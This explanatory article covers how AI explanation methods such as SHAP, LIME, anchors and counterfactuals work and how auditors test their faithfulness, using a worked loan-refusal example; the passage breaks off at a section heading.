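# Explainability and the auditing of AI systems: how a system's justification is reviewed and assessed

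## What an audit is and where explanations enter it

Explainability is the degree to which people can get an understandable account of how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. An audit is an independent, evidence-based assessment of a system or a decision against criteria stated in advance. Explainability began as a topic in computer science and auditing in bookkeeping, but both now apply when organisations use software to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit payment. The person affected wants to know the reason for the decision. A court, a supervisory authority or the organisation's own auditors also want to know whether the decision was right. They often have to start with the organisation's explanation, and must then check whether it accurately describes the system and what it proves.

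A hypothetical bank scores loan applications on the applicant's yearly income, credit utilisation (the share of the credit limit already used) and account age. Every applicant starts with 60 points.

score = 60 + income in thousands of euros − 0.5 × utilisation in percentage points + 3 × account age in years

The bank approves a loan at 70 points or more. One applicant earns 28 thousand euros, has drawn 70% of the limit and has held the account for two years. The score is 60 + 28 − 35 + 6 = 59, eleven points short, so the bank refuses the loan.

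### The parts of an audit

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based comparison with pre-existing standards. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) adopts a similar definition from the engineering body IEEE, which defines a software audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to the applicable rules, plans and specifications. An audit in this sense needs an object, criteria, evidence, an assessor independent of the people under review, and a finding.

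In the loan case, the object of the audit could be this one refusal, the formula, or the whole lending process, including any staff who can overrule a score. The result also depends on the criteria. Raji and colleagues give the example of a power plant that produces electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings, so it passes an audit of reliability and fails an audit of harm. The bank's formula could add up every score correctly and still break the bank's lending policy. The evidence would include the application file, the version of the formula in force that day and the system's logs. The finding is the assessor's conclusion on whether the object meets the criteria. Without criteria, a reviewer can still form an opinion about the refusal, but nobody can say what would have counted as failing.

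Auditors differ in how independent they are and how much they can see. An organisation's own employees carry out internal audits, often before a product's launch, and third parties carry out external ones. Employees can look at training data and earlier versions of the model, and they can talk to the people who built it. According to Raji and colleagues, outsiders see only the model's outputs, for example by sending queries through a programming interface, because companies often protect the rest as trade secrets. Verma and colleagues describe an outsider with more access, who examines datasets, documentation and logs and may have a legal right to interview staff. Both kinds exist, since a journalist and a supervisor's examiner are equally external to the bank but have very different powers.

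Internal auditors lack credibility. Verma and colleagues report that the public and outside stakeholders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because firms run them in different ways and rarely share the results. Raji and colleagues think a set procedure could partly remedy this. They cite surveys of tax compliance in several countries, which found that a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect the result.

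### Auditability and its neighbours

Writers on AI often use auditability, transparency and explainability as if they were one thing. Variations on the loan case pull them apart.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system: its design, its data, how it reaches decisions and how people use it. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) points out that this can mean simply making the information available. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large neural network and publishes the code and several million numerical weights. The system is then transparent because anyone can download the model, but it is not interpretable because nobody can follow how it reaches a decision.

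An interpretable model is one whose own calculation a competent person can follow. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) require that users be able to analyse the mechanism mathematically. The three-input formula easily meets this condition, and would still meet it if the bank kept it secret, so a model can be interpretable without being transparent.

An explanation is an account of how or why a system produced an output, and someone can supply one for a model that is not interpretable. For example, a separate program could analyse the neural network's refusals and report that high utilisation contributes most to them. The network is then explainable, at least in part, but no easier to follow. A model is interpretable if a competent person can trace its calculation without such a program.

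A system is auditable when its properties and records make an independent assessment possible. A loan officer may give an applicant a clear and correct explanation, but if the bank then updates its formula and keeps neither the old version nor the applicant's figures, an auditor who arrives a year later cannot check that explanation. Verma and colleagues define auditability by documentation, traceable data and access to logs, and they say that a system can be auditable whether or not it is inherently transparent or explainable. The bank could also be auditable without publishing anything, by opening all its records to an auditor under a duty of confidence.

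A justification gives reasons and evidence showing that a decision was right by a stated criterion. "The score was 59 and the threshold is 70" explains a refusal but does not show whether 70 is a sensible threshold. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019), a paper on military decision support, similarly distinguishes showing that a system "did the thing right" from showing that it "did the right thing".

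Usage in the field is looser than these definitions suggest. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) describes interpretability as a system's ability to provide meaning to a human in understandable terms, which is close to what explainability means above. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviewed 105 studies of software that adjusts its own behaviour while running, and found that only 56 defined explainability, even counting implicit definitions. That review covers a neighbouring field, not credit scoring, but anyone reading a standard that requires "interpretable" or "explainable" AI should first check how it defines those terms.

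### Explainable to whom, and about what

*Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) draws on 229 papers and a workshop with philosophers and psychologists to offer a definition that allows for some of this variety. A system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, exactly when some explainer E enables A to understand X in C by giving A a body of information I. For the refused loan, S is the scoring system, X is the refusal, I could be the formula with the applicant's three figures filled in, and E could be a bank employee. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), an earlier attempt at a similar definition, allows the explainer to be the system itself, another system or a human expert. It adds that an explanation which exists only in theory does not make a system explainable.

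Whether an explanation is adequate can depend on who receives it. "Your credit utilisation is too high" may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what to improve, but it is useless to an auditor who has to recompute the score. The military paper just mentioned treats examiners, such as auditors and ombudsmen, as a separate group from the people whom a decision affects, and proposes a single layered explanation with the information for all the groups.

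More practically, context matters to auditors because circumstances can change between a decision and its explanation. Leue and colleagues distinguish the context of the event from the context of its explanation. In their example, a man fails to get a coffee from a smart machine and only later receives a message about it on his phone. Most audits of single decisions also take place after a delay. If a bank refuses an applicant in March and the auditor asks about the decision in November, the formula, the applicant's finances and the staff may all have changed.

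Chazette and colleagues like defining explainability in terms of understanding because questionnaires or usability tests can measure understanding. But a false account can also make people feel that they understand. Leue and colleagues propose adding correctness to the definition, and for audits it seems hard to leave out.

According to Chazette and colleagues, explanations can support an audit by helping to identify a mistake by the system, helping people understand the underlying model, and letting them inspect its inner workings to judge whether these are acceptable. Their catalogue covers 57 software qualities that explainability may affect. Both in the literature and among the experts they consulted, the effect on auditability is rated as positive and the effect on trade secrets as negative. The catalogue is based on published claims and expert expectations, and it includes no measurement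 of whether auditors reach better findings with explanations than without them.

### Giving an account to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, which is widely used in public administration, the forum needs the power to challenge a decision as well as an explanation of it.

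The actor in the loan case is the bank, not the formula, because algorithms are not moral or legal agents, as Raji and colleagues note. The forum might be a court, an ombudsman or a financial supervisor, depending on the law. If the bank only posts its formula on a website, it is transparent but not yet accountable by Bovens's standard, because no particular forum is examining what it did. A refusal letter that gives a reason also falls short if the applicant has nowhere to take it. For Bovens, being held to account differs from just providing information because the actor may face consequences.

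Bovens counts audit offices among the forums and observes that many of them can expose waste and recommend improvements but cannot enforce anything. Parliament or a minister has to do that. An auditor's finding on the refused loan may therefore be a judgement in its own right or evidence for another body's judgement.

Explanations are part of what the actor must supply at the start of the relationship, and the forum then tests them by asking questions. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* treats explainability as one input to accountability, alongside traceability and auditability, and notes that the latter two generally require logs.

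### How explanation became audit material

Auditors dealt with opaque machines long before machine learning. Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems directly.

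Michael Power, professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), argued in 1996 that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase quoted by Verma and colleagues. According to the LSE's account of this research, organisations were adopting quantitative performance measures to give auditors and inspectors something to inspect, and the measures then changed how the organisations worked. Critics objected that Power relied too heavily on Britain, picked cases where the effect was already present, and named no mechanism. Power concedes these weaknesses in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) and responds with a later model of how audit trails form. Even a weaker version of the idea applies to AI. A bank that expects auditors to ask for explanations will start producing them, and may produce some mainly to have them on file.

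The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, presented on 8 April 2019 by a group of experts the Commission had appointed, cover both explanation, listed under transparency, and auditability, listed under accountability. They call for explanations suited to the stakeholder concerned. They define auditability as making it possible to assess algorithms, data and design processes, and call for systems to be open to independent auditing where an application affects fundamental rights. The guidelines add that business models and intellectual property need not always become public, a reservation repeated in *Ethical principles*, guidance from the European research project PANELFIT.

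Raji and colleagues turned auditability into a procedure the following year. Their internal audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting artifacts, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, which together form what they call a "transparency trail". Much of this evidence concerns how a team built the system rather than any single output. In one worked example, a smile detector for photo booths, the datasheet for the training photographs shows that 77.8% of the people in them were 45 or younger. An explanation of the detector's output for one photograph would be unlikely to include that fact. They also cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas, who argue that reviewers must seek explanations of both a model and the process behind it.

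Opinion has since divided on how close the tie is. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) calls explanations vital to auditability, while Verma and colleagues treat them as an important contribution that an audit can sometimes manage without. Much depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. About the refused loan, an auditor could ask:

- Does the formula in force on the day of the decision really give 59 for these inputs?
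- Where did the figures of 28 thousand euros, 70% and two years come from, and are they correct?
- Which of the three inputs did most to keep the score below 70, and compared with which other applicants?
- What would the applicant have had to change to get the loan?
- Does the reason that the bank gave the applicant match the calculation?
- Would the bank have refused anyone else with the same three figures?
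- Why is the threshold 70, and what evidence links scores below it to missed repayments?
- Could the bank have chosen another formula, equally well supported by its data, that would have approved this applicant?
- Does the weight on account age put young people or recent immigrants at a disadvantage, and can the bank defend that?
- Did any member of staff look at the case, and could that person have overruled the score?
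- Which records has the bank kept that would let someone outside it work through these questions a year from now?

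## How the main explanation methods work

An auditor needs an explanation of the model's output to find out which input did most to keep the applicant's score below 70, or what the applicant would have had to change. The bank's three-input formula is simple enough for the auditor to read the explanation directly from it. For a neural network, the auditor would have to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes for a finished model. Researchers published four of the best-known methods (LIME, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and anchors) between 2016 and 2018. The methods give different kinds of answer, and someone has to choose settings for each that can change the result.

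### Interpretable models

An auditor with the formula and the application file can recompute the score of 59 by hand and can score any other applicant, real or invented, the same way. "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," Lundberg and Lee wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

Weighted sums are only one kind of interpretable model. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a decision list applies the first rule that fits. A generalised additive model adds up one curve per input, so going from 80% to 90% utilisation can take off more points than going from 10% to 20%. In each case the auditor needs the whole model, and the bank makes the important choices when building it, such as how many inputs to use or how deep to make the tree. Size matters because nobody can follow a linear model with hundreds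 or thousands of contributing inputs, even if every weight can be inspected, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Many still prefer opaque models. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues attribute this mainly to an observed trade-off between performance and interpretability in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*. The trade-off does not appear everywhere. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues used the records of 1,000 German loan applicants to train and test four kinds of model. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much like the bank's, classified 74% of the test cases correctly, compared with 75% for a random forest,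 70% for a neural network and 69% for gradient-boosted trees. With 200 test cases, differences of a few points could be due to chance, and the experiment was designed to study explanations rather than accuracy.

Even the bank's formula does not determine which input was the main reason for the refusal. Utilisation seems to be a reason because it takes away 35 points, while the other two inputs add points. The age of the account may be another, since the applicant's two-year-old account adds only 6 points and the average applicant's adds 24. Whether that shortfall is a reason for the refusal depends on whom one compares the applicant with.

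### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explicitly compares the applicant's score with the average score of a reference group and divides the difference among the inputs. The rule for dividing it comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share what a group of players earn together. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used the rule to explain predictions before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. Lundberg and Lee also showed that several existing methods, including LIME, produced explanations of the same additive form.

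The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the expected score when only the inputs in the set S are known. In the most common version, a program keeps the applicant's own values for the inputs in S, fills in the others from members of the reference group, and averages the resulting scores. Suppose the reference group is all applicants, who on average earn 35 thousand euros, have drawn 50% of their limit, have held their accounts for eight years and score 94. With no inputs known, v is 94. Adding the applicant's income lowers it to 87, then adding utilisation lowers it to 77 and adding account age lowers it to 59. Income therefore accounts for −7 points, utilisation for −10 and account age for −18.

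The order of these steps makes no difference here, because the formula just adds its terms. In a model whose inputs interact, it does. Suppose the bank also deducted 6 points from anyone who earns less than 30 thousand and has drawn more than 60%. Whichever of the two values the program put in second would trigger the deduction and take all the blame for it. Shapley's rule avoids this by averaging over every possible order. For a model with d inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

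φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when i is added to S. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one input, and 1/3 for the set with both other inputs. Income and utilisation would each get 3 points of the extra deduction.

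Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, inputs with interchangeable effects get equal shares, an input that never has an effect gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that the proof takes the value function as given. Someone must first decide what it means not to know an input, and different decisions lead to different SHAP values for the same model and person.

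### The choice of reference group

For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference group's average. This makes it easy to change the group. On average, approved applicants with short credit histories earn 40 thousand, have drawn 60%, have held their accounts for three years and score 79.

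| Reference group | Average score | Income | Utilisation | Account age | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 94 | −7 | −10 | −18 | 59 |
| Approved applicants with short histories | 79 | −12 | −5 | −3 | 59 |

Account age is the main reason in the first row and income in the second. Both sets of figures are exact. The first explains why the applicant scored below the average applicant, and the second explains why the bank refused this person when it lends to others with new accounts. A supervisor who suspects that the bank is too hard on people with new accounts would want the first comparison, but the bank could avoid the issue by presenting the second instead, without writing anything false. "Account age: −18" is therefore incomplete until the bank says who is in the reference group.

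*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends choosing the reference group deliberately, as part of the question, rather than leaving it as a detail of the software. *Do not explain without context* (2021) uses a credit-scoring model to compare one defaulter with all applicants, other defaulters, and customers who repaid. The SHAP values computed against customers who repaid resembled those computed against all applicants, because default and repayment were unevenly represented in the data.

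Another setting is which output the program explains. It could explain the decision, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, instead of the score. If it compares the applicant with one average member of each group, the results change again. With the average of all applicants as the comparison, the program attributes two thirds of the refusal to account age and one sixth to each of the other two inputs, even though utilisation lowered the score more than income did. With the average approved newcomer, it attributes the whole refusal to income, because the applicant's income alone lowers the score from 79 to 67, below the threshold, while the other two values together lower it only to 71, which is still high enough for approval.

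The choice is harder when inputs are correlated. If the program fills in each unknown input independently of the known ones, it can create applicants who would rarely exist in reality, such as a person with a tiny income and an enormous credit history. A conditional value function avoids this by averaging only over people who share the known values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP this way, although their practical shortcuts assume that the inputs are independent. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent. The conditional version can give points to an input that the formula does not contain. If the file also recorded dates of birth, knowing that an applicant is 22 would lower the expected account age and with it the expected score, so part of the reduction would be attributed to the date of birth. That would mislead an auditor who wants to know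 what the formula computes, but it could help one who wants to know whether scores vary with age.

How much access SHAP needs depends on the version. KernelSHAP needs only query access to the model and records from the reference group. An exact calculation covers every set of inputs, 8 sets for three inputs and more than a million for twenty. KernelSHAP therefore usually samples these sets and estimates the values by regression, and someone has to choose how many to sample. TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly for models made of decision trees, but it needs access to the trees themselves.

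### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) describes how a model behaves close to one case. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a way of explaining any classifier without looking inside it. A program goes through four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance loan applications with slightly different figures.
2. It runs the model on each copy and notes the output.
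3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original. The 2016 paper uses exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how far the neighbourhood extends.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted copies, usually a linear one limited to a small number of inputs.

The weights in the simple model are the explanation. The bank's formula is already linear, so if the program works directly with the applicant's three figures and keeps all of them, it recovers the bank's own weights of 1, −0.5 and 3 for any kernel width. These weights are points per unit, not shares of a gap, so they depend on the units. Account age has the largest weight when recorded in years, but the smallest in size, 0.25, when recorded in months. Rescaling the inputs removes this dependence but requires choosing how to rescale them.

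With a neural network, the kernel width can matter a lot. Suppose the score falls gently as utilisation rises to 75%, then steeply after that. For an applicant at 70%, a narrow neighbourhood gives utilisation a small weight and a wide one gives it a large weight. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the model curves sharply even near the case. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the sampled copies and reporting the result to the user.

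LIME can reveal a defect that accuracy figures don't show. In the original paper, a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism was right on 94% of the texts held back for testing. LIME showed that, for one message, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A classifier that relies on such words can't be expected to work on ordinary prose.

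LIME only needs to query the model, but because it samples at random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. In an experiment on synthetic data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable. It also notes that LIME takes more computation than the versions of SHAP designed for particular types of model. KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear model to altered copies of the case. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make this regression return Shapley values, which differ from LIME's usual weights.

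### Anchors

Readers of a LIME explanation cannot tell how far from the original case it still holds. In "This movie is not bad", for example, the word "not" counts towards a positive review, and a reader might wrongly expect the same in "not good". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who invented LIME, raised this problem themselves. Their later method, presented in *Anchors* (2018), instead produces a rule that is enough to determine the outcome almost regardless of the other inputs.

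A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same output as the case under review, and the 2018 paper requires at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all cases to which it applies. For the refused loan, one possible anchor is "income of at most 30 thousand, utilisation of at least 60%, and an account no more than three years old". The highest score anyone can reach under that rule is 60 + 30 − 30 + 9 = 69, so its precision is 100%. Dropping the condition on utilisation would widen the coverage, but someone with an income of 30 thousand, a three-year-old account and 58% utilisation scores exactly 70 and gets the loan. The precision of the shorter rule depends on how common such people are in the population from which the program draws its cases.

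To find an anchor, the program starts from an empty rule and tries adding one condition at a time. It samples cases for each candidate rule until it can identify the most precise one with sufficient confidence, keeps that rule, and stops once the rule passes the threshold. If several rules pass, the one with the greatest coverage is preferable. The 2018 paper applied the method to a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. For one borrower, the anchor was a FICO score, a widely used American credit score, of 649 or less. For another, it combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000.

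Finding an anchor requires querying the model and having a source of realistic cases. Someone must choose the precision threshold and the bands into which the program divides continuous inputs such as income. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns that these bands can create arbitrary cut-offs, that checking precision takes a lot of sampling, and that a search sometimes finds no suitable rule. Cases close to the decision boundary are likely to need longer rules. An anchor for the refused loan shows the applicant which circumstances were enough for a refusal, but not how to change them.

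### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. The applicant was eleven points short, and any one of these changes would have been enough:

- an income of 39 thousand euros instead of 28 thousand
- utilisation of 48% instead of 70%
- an account age of 5.67 years instead of two

Smaller changes can also be combined, for instance an income of 33 thousand and utilisation of 58%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements as a way to help people understand a decision, challenge it or get a better result next time, without having to explain the inside of the model. Their method searches for an altered case x′ that makes the following quantity small:

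λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the desired output, and d measures how far x′ is from the original case x. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. A simple search only needs to query the model, but the paper's optimiser also uses the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs.

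The main setting is the distance d. If d is the sum of the squared changes in the units the bank uses, the nearest approval for the refused applicant raises income by 1.07 thousand euros, lowers utilisation by 0.54 percentage points and raises account age by 3.22 years. The search mostly changes account age because one year counts the same as one thousand euros of income. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely people differ on it, and adding up the results. If these deviations are 10 thousand euros, 25 percentage points and two years, the three single changes have distances of 1.1, 0.88 and 1.83, and paying down debt becomes the nearest way to approval.

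Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. For a student predicted to do worse than average, they looked for the smallest change that would produce an average prediction. With unweighted squared distance, the smallest change was to raise the earlier grade average from 2.7 to an absurd 8.4 and the test score from 18.3 to 20.6. With the recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9. For both black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. They caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

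A change that is near in this sense may still be impractical. The applicant may be able to pay off debt within months but cannot speed up the 3.67 years the account needs. The method also treats inputs as independent, although someone who waits that long will probably have a different income. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen with the person's circumstances in mind. This approach suits the applicant better than the auditor. Krutský and colleagues want explanations for people affected by a decision to be intuitive and actionable, whereas for compliance checks they emphasize whether an expert can compare the explanation with existing knowledge.

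Software does not always find the nearest change. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong counterfactuals, the closest cases with a different outcome, from weak ones, which merely have a different outcome. "With an income of 45 thousand you would have got the loan" is true of the refused applicant, but it is a weak counterfactual and overstates the missing income by 6 thousand. The paper also proves limits on what these explanation methods reveal about complex models.

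### When methods disagree

An auditor who runs several methods to check that they agree may find that they conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Most considered it a disagreement if the explanations had different top inputs, a different order for them, or opposite signs for the same input, but did not mind if the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

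The researchers then turned these complaints into six measures and used them to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods across four datasets and eight models. The datasets covered criminal defendants, the German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan data, which had 20 inputs instead of seven, and stronger still for news text, where most pairs placed fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods compared pixel by pixel had a correlation of 0.001.

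Practitioners had no good way of settling the conflicts. The researchers showed another 25 people pairs of explanations for the network trained on defendants' data and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations conflicted, participants who were offered KernelSHAP chose it about two thirds of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that its result matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is a poor habit for an audit, because it favours whichever explanation makes the model look sensible. The paper also reports that 86% of respondents who had met the problem in their own work used personal rules of thumb or did not know what to do, but there were only 14 such respondents.

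Some of this disagreement has a harmless cause, which is that the methods compute different quantities. The gradients of the bank's formula are its weights, 1, −0.5 and 3, so account age comes first. Gradient times input multiplies these weights by the applicant's own values and gets 28, −35 and 6, which puts utilisation first. SHAP gives the same values when it compares the applicant with an imaginary one who has no income, no debt and a brand-new account, but it puts income first when the comparison is with the approved newcomers. These calculations produce three different main reasons, even though the formula is transparent and each calculation is exact. Krishna and colleagues also found that plain gradients and gradient times input consistently disagreed in their experiments. Sarpong and Commey argue that it would be strange if such methods did agree.

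More recent studies focus on LIME and SHAP. On credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that the two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) over the eight shared inputs was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few inputs. The overlap could partly reassure an auditor, but the top reason given in a refusal letter would depend on the method used.

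*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the classifier fixed and changed only how a person's age was recorded, grouping exact values into bands. The predicted class changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class while their SHAP values changed a lot. The SHAP value for age moved by more than its random variation in all six test conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from one run to the next, enough to hide the effect of the bands, so this difference doesn't show that LIME is more robust. In the loan case, a bank that recorded every account under five years old as 2.5 years would give the applicant 60.5 points and still refuse the loan. If the reference average stayed at eight years, the SHAP value for account age would go from −18 to −16.5.

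*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals in training the model. Users would see fewer contradictions, but an auditor could no longer treat agreement as independent confirmation, since the developer had trained the model to produce it. Financial supervisors are also wary of these tools. In *Managing explanations* (2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the tools' limitations, and cite guidance for insurers that suggests considering simpler models where the tools are inadequate.

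Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks for conflicting attributions. The reviewer first confirms that both methods explain the same output and treat the inputs at the same level of detail. The reviewer then compares the value functions and reference groups, and finally estimates the sampling error by running each method again with a larger budget. The conflict is a real disagreement about the model only if the attributions pass every check. The two sets of SHAP values for the refused loan fail the second check, so an auditor who received both would have to ask the bank why it had chosen each reference group.

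## When an explanation tells a reviewer something true about the model

The auditor now has the bank's SHAP values for the refused loan and knows which reference group the bank used, but still needs to find out whether those values describe the model that made the decision. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model actually computes. The auditor can check this by hand for the three-input formula. For a neural network, there are no known correct attributions to compare with, as Sarpong and Commey point out, so researchers have had to devise indirect tests.

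An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can closely reproduce the scores of one that doesn't. Rudin would call such an approximation a summary of predictions, not an explanation. It could still help an auditor check whether scores differ between groups, but it can't show how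 COMPAS calculates them.

### Tests of faithfulness

The most popular tests remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. If the explanation is faithful, removing those inputs should change the output a lot, and keeping only those inputs should change it little. But the bank's formula cannot score an applicant without an income, so the tester has to substitute another value. If the substitutes are the averages for all applicants, replacing account age moves the score most, by 18 points. If they are the averages for approved newcomers, replacing income moves it most, by 12 points, and if they are zeros, replacing utilisation moves it most, by 35 points. The explanation methods gave the same three "main reasons" when they used these values as their comparisons. Each explanation therefore passes a test that uses the same values it did and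 may fail the others.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear models in general. Replacing inputs with zero favours gradient times input, while adding random noise favours plain gradients. The paper also tests more than 15 attribution methods on an image-recognition network, using over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed depending on the replacement used. A related test starts from an empty image and adds the most important parts first. Its rankings were steadier, but 80% of its score came from images very unlike the network's training data. With such images, the output may change because the input is strange, which would make the change weak evidence of whether the missing part mattered. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic, though the paper proposes one that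 does better.

One way around this is to delete the top-ranked inputs from the whole dataset and train a new model. If the ranking is faithful, the new model should lose more accuracy than one trained after deleting the same number of inputs at random. However, the auditor then learns about the new model, not the one that refused the loan.

Infidelity is a test of sizes as well as rankings. Someone changes the inputs by an amount I, predicts the effect on the output from the attribution φ, and compares the prediction with the actual effect:

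infidelity = average of [ I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

The bank's own weights, 1, −0.5 and 3, have an infidelity of zero for any changes, because the formula is linear. The SHAP values, −7, −10 and −18, have a high infidelity. If income falls by one thousand euros, the score falls by 1 point, but the SHAP value of −7 would imply a rise of 7. The SHAP values are still exact, because they are shares of a gap, not points per unit. A bad result can therefore mean that the test doesn't suit the explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025), a paper on benchmarking these methods, describes such measures as only a rough guide to how methods compare.

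A more basic test is whether the explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the explanations. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, gave almost the same pictures with random weights as with trained ones. Its pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained model. Two other methods produced pictures that still looked similar after randomisation, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched, so a person looking at them could have missed the change.

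An explanation that fails this test stays the same when the model's weights are random, so it can't show what the model learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing only the "bare minimum". Sarpong and Commey's table of published randomisation results has no entries for SHAP or LIME, but one experiment suggests that SHAP needs checking too. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a breast-cancer classifier to 96% accuracy, then trained it again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart.

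Repeating the run on the same case shows how much of an explanation is due to random sampling. Stability tests alter the applicant's figures slightly and measure how much the explanation changes. The usual measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the attribution within a chosen distance of the case. A program that printed "utilisation: −10" for every applicant would pass both tests, so neither tests faithfulness. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this with an experiment in which randomising more of a network raised infidelity significantly but hardly changed max-sensitivity.

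An unstable explanation can also be faithful. Suppose again that the bank's model deducts 6 points from anyone who earns less than 30 thousand euros and has drawn more than 60%. If two otherwise identical applicants have both drawn more than 60%, and one earns just above 30 thousand and the other just below, they should get different explanations because the model treats them differently.

### What an explanation rules out

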